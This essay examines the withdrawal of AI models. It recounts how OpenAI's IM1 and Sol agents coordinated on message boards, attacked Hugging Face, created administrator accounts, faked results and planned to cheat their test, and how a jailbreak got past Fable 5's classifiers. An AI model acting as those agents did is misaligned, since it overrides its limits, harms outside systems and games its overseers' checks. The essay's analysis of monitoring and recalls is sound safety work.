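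OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) concedes that some early signs should have led to a faster response. On 27 June the test continued because nobody saw enough reason to stop it. The paper describes a new rule under which such a test would stop by default. After the most severe alerts, responders must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also building tools to halt tests by workload type, agent type or task, so that a pause needn't stop everything.

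OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring, which uses AI to read agents' reasoning, would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. Staff may get less warning of the next incident, because the company improved its detection of this kind of behaviour after studying this one.

### Why 700 agents don't give a fault rate

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated the agents' behaviour with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents across several models. About 1,200 agents on the main message board exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of those agents took part in the attack.

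Dividing 700 by the number of agents launched would not give the fault rate of one set of weights, even if the exact total were public. The result would be 3.5% for 20,000 agents, or 0.7% for 100,000.

The total mixes several models. About 95% of the attackers ran IM1 and 5% ran Sol, but OpenAI hasn't published how many agents of each kind it launched. METR's main search found 1,074 IM1 agents and 122 Sol agents that used the board. On these rough figures, about 60% of the IM1 agents on the board joined the attack, compared with 30% of the Sol agents. The difference may be due to the weights, but it may also be due to how much work each agent could do or when it found the board.

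The agents' tasks differed too. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and some of those are probably impossible. This 22% of the tasks made up 93% of those that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved:

$$\frac{0.93/198}{0.07/700} \approx 47.$$

Agents were also more likely to use the board when OpenAI let them reason more. An agent that solved an easy task in an hour may have had no reason to look for other agents, so its clean record is weak evidence about its weights.

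Finally, the agents influenced each other. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined in. A standard error that treats the 700 failures as independent would therefore be meaningless. In another run with identical weights, the first agent to post might have solved its task instead. The total might then have been much lower, or another board might have grown in its place, since agents had started a smaller one about five hours earlier.

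This partly answers whether the idea spread or each agent came up with it separately, since both happened. Agents invented message boards on several occasions, and more than 50 other agents were using the main one within hours of its creation.

The earlier model, in which $\theta(x)$ is the chance that a copy fails on input $x$, fits the evidence better than a single failure rate does. For IM1, $\theta$ seems to have been high when an agent had an impossible task, plenty of time and a board full of other agents' suggestions, and much lower otherwise. The overall share of agents that misbehaved then depends on how many of them OpenAI put in those conditions.

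### What the copies had in common

OpenAI's review of training records supports the view that the copies shared a tendency in their weights. During one of the training runs that contributed to IM1, the model probed its surroundings in forbidden ways more and more often, and serious cases of unauthorised communication increased. Training had rewarded some of this behaviour, because an agent that completed its task by improper means could still score highly. OpenAI believes the improvised messaging developed from training in which agents were allowed to work together.

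IM1 had also trained while the first message board existed, so a weakness in one internal service may have become a fault in every copy of the model. By 5 July, repairing the service could no longer undo what the model had learned.

Shared weights didn't make every agent behave alike, though. Some agents that found the board refused to take part, and one described the attack as "clearly unethical". One agent suggested emailing the owner of a dataset to request access, but another agent, which was probably taking part in the attack itself, vetoed this as social engineering. A search of about 1,300 transcripts found between three and six in which an agent considered alerting a human, but none of these agents did so.

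The weights of IM1 can't be the whole explanation either, because Sol agents, which have different weights, also joined the attack. Wijk and colleagues note that other companies' agents have also improvised message boards. Training methods shared by several models could be part of the cause, in which case withdrawing one family wouldn't be enough. OpenAI went further and paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, for the latest models it planned to deploy. Its largest planned run was still on hold on 26 August, and OpenAI later said it had restarted that run on 28 August.

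Sol, unlike IM1, stayed in service. In the test it had run with weakened safeguards, without the instructions and checks that customers' copies have. OpenAI later built a new test of how readily a model attacks computer systems outside its task, and found that ChatGPT's normal instructions and software can reduce this tendency more than a hundredfold. If that finding holds, changing the configuration may be enough for Sol. However, these are the company's own preliminary results for one kind of behaviour, and even after a hundredfold reduction, a fault that appeared in 2% of tasks would still appear in one in 5,000.

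Keeping Sol in service also affected the investigation. METR's team had far too many transcripts to read, so they used Sol, the model under investigation, to analyse most of them. They caught it making errors and sometimes adopting the point of view of the agent it was reading about. They didn't catch it lying, but they weren't confident they would have noticed if it had.

### Locking the weights

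Calvin had good reason to want the robots destroyed, because a robot in a ship's hold can still act. Stored weights and paused instances can't do anything, so locking them securely prevents harm as effectively as deleting them. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which costs only about $50 a month to store at ordinary cloud prices.

OpenAI moved the checkpoints of IM1's family into restricted storage and removed the available copies from their original locations. It also began *rekeying* the checkpoints, or changing their encryption keys. Removing the old copies matters because anyone who still had one and its old key could open it even after the rekeying.

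If every remaining copy is encrypted, staff can also easily destroy the model later by deleting the keys, which makes all the copies unreadable. The main advantage of deletion is that nobody can then steal the weights from storage or decide to use them again. Neither locking nor deletion helps with a copy nobody knows about, such as the checkpoint that staff found on 29 July.

Locked weights are useful as evidence because IM1 is a rare example of a model that developed serious misbehaviour by itself, and researchers have mostly had to practise finding hidden faults on models in which somebody planted one. Locking the weights also lets the developer reverse the withdrawal if the fault turns out to lie mainly in the tasks and the missing safeguards. Some developers also keep old weights for other reasons. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every publicly released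 model for at least as long as the company exists, partly because it isn't sure whether models have interests of their own.

But restricting access to a model tightly enough to prevent misuse also prevents testing. METR's investigators couldn't run IM1, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either. The investigators therefore couldn't replay the agents' contexts on IM1 and its earlier checkpoints, which might have shown whether a rollback would have been enough.

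### Returning to use, one workload at a time

OpenAI is approving models for specific workloads instead of declaring a model safe in general. Each approval comes with conditions on the environment, network access, instructions, monitoring and review. ExploitGym stayed disabled, and OpenAI didn't automatically clear less risky cybersecurity tests. OpenAI now requires monitoring of a model's reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or tests. For models in the class of Astra, its next flagship, OpenAI requires this monitoring whenever they use tools.

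This approach suits a fault that depends on the situation, but such a fault also makes a good record in one workload weak evidence about another. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of long runs on impossible tasks and never on anything else. A trial using only solvable tasks would never reveal the fault. If 22% of the tasks are impossible, the same share that went unsolved in ExploitGym, the model misbehaves in 2.2% of runs, and the developer needs about 135 long runs for a 95% chance of seeing it happen. With only impossible tasks, the developer needs 29. So before approving a new workload, a developer should test the model under the conditions that brought out the fault, including tasks with no solution, large budgets and messages from other agents.

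The agents in such a trial also need to be separate from each other. If they can communicate, one failure may lead to a hundred more, and the developer will again be unable to work out the failure rate from the total number of failures.

### What stops when the instances stop

Deleting or locking weights doesn't affect what instances have already left behind. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found material from the earlier attacks in the package service and used it to regain administrator access. Shutting down IM1 alone wouldn't have prevented this. Responders also had to rebuild the compromised systems, and they removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created.

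Ending a single session could achieve even less. The agent that started the main message board passed its notes to a newer agent with the same task and a much larger budget, and the newer agent then directed hundreds of others. If OpenAI had stopped the first agent after the handover, the work would have continued.

A larger, unexplained stop seems to have had more effect. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, many agents stopped at once, including the most important coordinators of the attack. Activity fell sharply before Hugging Face locked out the rest the following day. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process probably killed these runs. As a result, the researchers couldn't establish how the agents would have used what they had found, or whether their plan to cheat the test would have worked.

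Stopping an instance loses any unsaved context. Even without a deliberate shutdown, most of METR's transcripts were missing some activity, partly because the agents' environments sometimes reset to an earlier state. One agent found messages of its own that it didn't remember sending. Another agent's transcript ended about three and a half hours before a program the agent had started posted a message to the board. The saved records weren't entirely reliable either, since about 7% of the transcripts contained at least one result that an agent had faked, in what looked like small experiments.

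The investigators still recovered a little over 90% of the activity on the board, because OpenAI had stored the transcripts as the agents worked and copied the board on 20 July. A developer that saves nothing until an emergency has to choose between losing evidence and letting the agents continue while it makes copies. Agents were reading stored secrets on 19 July, so even a short delay could have caused serious harm.

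## Ordered withdrawals, and copies the operator cannot reach

OpenAI decided for itself when to stop IM1 and which copies to include. In June 2026 the US government imposed a similar decision on Anthropic for two models already on the market. Anthropic disputed that anything was seriously wrong with them.

### Three days on the market

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Mythos 5 went only to a small group of partners who defend computer systems. Fable 5 was available to everyone and had stronger safeguards, including *classifiers*, which are smaller AI systems that check conversations and block dangerous requests.

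Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and sells access to its models, found a *jailbreak*, a way around these safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon told Anthropic, and on 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also told the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. According to Fortune (2026), Jassy said he was worried about the cyber abilities of all the leading models, including those from other companies.

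Officials spent hours the next day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the new model. Axios's *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source at the company who said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes the order, which required a licence before any "foreign person" anywhere could have access to either model. The order covered foreign nationals living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign staff, and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. By about 10 p.m. Anthropic had switched Fable 5 off for everyone.

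### The dispute over the jailbreak

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argued that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. No company can yet make a model that resists every jailbreak, so the same standard would stop nearly all new releases. Anthropic later gave eight other models the task from Amazon's one exploit, and all of them, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, produced the same code. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, told Axios that the researchers had asked what any defender would ask. More than 80 security executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated, according to the law firm Spencer Fane.

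The government based its case partly on how Anthropic had responded. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused officials' request to fix the problem or withdraw the model (Nolan, 2026, *A warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic’s Mythos model*). Digital Today reports that the National Security Agency reviewed Amazon's findings and that officials considered the evidence sufficient. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau, told a House committee that the government had based the order on its own evaluation of the risk, not on a phone call (S&P Global, 2026). Semafor's unnamed sources said officials suspected that a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak. That would have been a strong reason to act quickly, but Semafor couldn't establish what evidence supported the suspicion, and Anthropic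 says the White House never raised it.

Anthropic's tests show that Amazon's results gave an attacker nothing new, but they can't establish what else a variation on the same technique might unlock, which was the more important question on 12 June. Officials who didn't know the answer had some reason to prefer a reversible pause to leaving the model in service. But Anthropic says that its own teams, the US and British governments and private testers had together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards, and that nobody had found a *universal* jailbreak, one that opens up a wide range of harmful abilities. It also says that government researchers have since tested both the old and the new safeguards and consider them extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, the original safeguards were probably better than the order implied.

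### Why everyone lost access

The CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the order didn't require a general shutdown. Anthropic shut the models down for everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. A car maker that didn't record which vehicles got a bad batch of brakes likewise has to recall a whole season's production.

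Even a fairly good check would have left Anthropic in breach. If Fable 5 had 100 million users, half of them foreign nationals, and a quick check wrongly let through 1% of that half, 500,000 people would still have had access without a licence.

In a brake recall, some cars are sound, and better records would identify them. But every copy of Fable 5 had the same weakness in its safeguards, and Anthropic couldn't tell its customers apart. Better records would have let it keep the model available to Americans, who could have used Amazon's technique as easily as anyone else. The order also covered Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards to bypass and was open only to selected users. The order's scope therefore makes little sense as a response to the jailbreak, and makes more sense if officials mainly wanted to keep the models' abilities away from foreign military and intelligence services.

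A fix for the jailbreak would have changed the configuration for all users, for example by sending every cybersecurity request to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. That might have taken hours, and most uses of Fable 5 would have continued. But it wouldn't have satisfied the order, because foreign nationals would still have had access to the model.

Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to look for every program that called either model, including programs that referred to the model by another name or switched automatically to the newest version. Many customers had a substitute because Opus 4.8 remained available, whereas an airline usually has no substitute for a grounded fleet.

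### Restoration and its conditions

The less restricted model, Mythos 5, came back first. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that on 26 June Lutnick allowed it to go to a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. This was possible because Mythos 5 had few customers and Anthropic knew who they were. The list identified who could receive the model, much as serial numbers identify which vehicles to recall.

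Fable 5 had to wait for a new classifier and returned on 1 July, the day after the government lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic says the classifier blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time and passes the blocked requests to Opus 4.8. An attacker can try again, and if each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, 300 attempts would have a 95% chance of at least one success. But Anthropic says the answers that get through aren't detailed enough to help an attacker. Hundreds of blocked requests from one account should also be easy to notice.

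The classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Suppose one programming request in 100,000 used the technique and the classifier wrongly blocked 1% of the rest. It would block about a thousand harmless requests for every one that used the technique. A less capable model answers the blocked requests, but the same error rate would be intolerable if each false positive meant scrapping a unit. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout* (2026), some users complained that the restored model was more restricted.

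*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists the three conditions in Lutnick's final letter. Anthropic must look for and fix security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick can reimpose the controls if the company breaks these commitments or circumstances change.

Anthropic is also drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score how much a jailbreak adds to what an attacker can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. Amazon's technique would score low on the first measure if Anthropic's tests are right. If both sides had accepted such a scale before 12 June, they could have argued about scores instead of whether a jailbreak was "narrow".

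### The legal power to recall a model

Lutnick relied on export-control law, which Congress didn't write as a recall power. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), calls the order novel partly because the Commerce Department had never treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. The firm's other reason is that the department had advised companies for years that letting someone use software over the internet is not an export. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department authority over remote access, which suggests the department may not have that authority yet. According to Harvard Law Review, one of the rules Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence in a few countries, including Russia and China, while his order covered foreign nationals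 from all countries.

On 23 June, a customer, Legion LegalTech, sued to overturn the order (The Next Web, 2026), a week before the government lifted it. Four members of the House wrote to Lutnick to ask what evidence he had, what would persuade him to restore access, and whether other public models had the same abilities (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). A car maker can find answers to most of the equivalent questions in published rules.

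Another federal agency, the Federal Trade Commission, has made companies delete models altogether. In a 2021 settlement, it required the photo app Everalbum to destroy facial recognition models built from users' pictures. The order was a remedy for misusing people's data, though, and didn't depend on the models being faulty.

The European Union has a more explicit power. The AI Act defines a recall as dealing with systems that deployers already have, and a withdrawal as stopping a system in the supply chain from reaching the market. A company that runs its own model can do both by switching it off.

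Article 20 of the Act covers high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring. A provider that has reason to think its system breaks the rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and tell distributors and deployers. A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed these duties until December 2027 at the earliest. Once they apply, national authorities will be able to have a system recalled even for missing paperwork if the provider doesn't fix the problem in time (AI Act Service Desk's *Article 83*).

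General-purpose models such as Fable 5 come under the Commission instead. The current text of *Article 93*, published by the AI Act Service Desk, lets the Commission request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model "where necessary and appropriate". The Commission's enforcement powers began in August 2026. If a provider refuses such a request, Article 101 lets the Commission fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

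The procedure is slower than Lutnick's. The Commission may first hold a structured dialogue with the provider, and can make any commitments the provider offers legally binding. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* reproduces the recital that gives providers the same procedural rights as makers of other products, including at least ten working days to respond unless the matter is too urgent.

The power also doesn't cover models that a company uses only for research or development before putting them on the market, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves them out. So the Commission probably couldn't have ordered OpenAI to shut down IM1.

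### Copies that have left the developer's servers

Anthropic could obey the order within hours because it and its cloud partners ran the copies that customers used. Developers have much less control over weights that somebody else holds:

| Copy | What the developer can do | What gets in the way |
|---|---|---|
| A customer's own installation | Warn the customer, supply corrected weights, end the licence | The customer has to install the new weights and delete the old ones |
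| Published weights | Take down its own copy, publish a corrected one, ask other sites to follow | Every existing download still works |
| A fine-tuned descendant | Trace it through its published description and warn whoever made it | Its file hash differs from the original's, and the description may be missing or false |
| Stolen weights | Ask websites to remove them, sue if it can identify the thief | The thief has no reason to cooperate |

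Meta had this problem in 2023 with its first LLaMA models, which it licensed to approved researchers for non-commercial use. About a week after the announcement, somebody posted a link to the weights on the forum 4chan. Meta sent takedown notices, but people were sharing the files directly with each other, so no single website could stop the sharing by removing them. Within weeks, enthusiasts were running the models on laptops. The licence still had some effect on companies that wanted to obey the law, and other developers trained freely licensed replacements from scratch.

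Removing weights from their main host didn't work much better for Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that the collection of links behind its training data included links to more than a thousand confirmed images of child sexual abuse. It recommended that, where feasible, websites stop distributing models based on version 1.5 that had no added safety measures. Runway, which had published the weights, removed them from Hugging Face in August 2024. Other users had copies, and the same weights were soon back on the site under another account. Removal makes a model harder to find, which may put off casual users, but it doesn't affect copies people already have.

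Patches also work only if the holder installs them. Many car owners ignore recalls even though the repair would make them safer, and someone who downloaded a model because it lacks a safeguard has a reason to keep the old version. Anthropic's remedy for Fable 5 would not work on a downloaded copy, because the classifier is a separate program that the user could choose not to run. Safeguards trained into the weights aren't permanent either. In 2023 Simon Lermen and colleagues removed most of the safety training from Meta's largest Llama 2 chat model for less than $200.

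EU law makes some allowance for copies the provider cannot reach. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus, bans systems that generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate images if the provider hasn't taken reasonable precautions. When people get around those precautions, the provider must take corrective measures, but only ones that are reasonable given how it released the system, and the regulation mentions "open-source releases" as an example. The AI Act's definition of a recall covers any measure *aiming* to take a system out of service, so a developer could arguably meet that definition while thousands of copies keep running.

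### Deciding whether to publish

Publishing a model's weights is irreversible, like building on natural land in Arrow and Fisher's work, so a developer needs to be more confident in a model before publishing it than before serving it from its own computers. Suppose a sound model is worth $100 million if the developer serves it and $120 million if it publishes the weights, because more people can use them. A faulty model is worth nothing and does $50 million of damage a month. The developer would notice the fault after two months. It could then switch off a model it serves, limiting the damage to $100 million, but published copies would stay in use for three years and do $1.8 billion of damage.

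With these figures, serving the model is worthwhile if the chance of a fault is below 50%. Publishing the weights is worthwhile only if the chance is below about 6%, and is better than serving only if it is below about 1.2%. A developer that is 95% sure its model is sound should therefore serve it rather than publish the weights.

Publication looks better if similar weights are already available. If attackers could do nine-tenths of the damage with another model, they gain much less from this one, and the 1.2% threshold rises to about 10.5%. Anthropic used the same reasoning about Amazon's jailbreak, and both arguments need tests of what existing models can do.

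Some users want a model that nobody can recall. After the June suspension, the French presidential candidate Bruno Retailleau, whom Nolan quotes, warned that a country dependent on others for its technology can be unplugged overnight. A hospital that runs its own copy of a published model doesn't face that risk. Outside researchers can also replay a failure on published weights, which METR's investigators couldn't do with IM1. These benefits may justify publishing a model whose worst faults would be mild. For the model in the example, with a 5% chance of a fault, publishing would be as good as serving only if these benefits raised the value of publishing a sound model from $120 million to about $190 million.

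A developer can also serve a model itself before publishing its weights, which lets it gather evidence while it can still decide not to publish. But a year without incidents behind classifiers and monitoring is weak evidence about how the model behaves without them. Before publishing, the developer should test the model with the safeguards off and after a small amount of fine-tuning, because some people who download it will run it that way.
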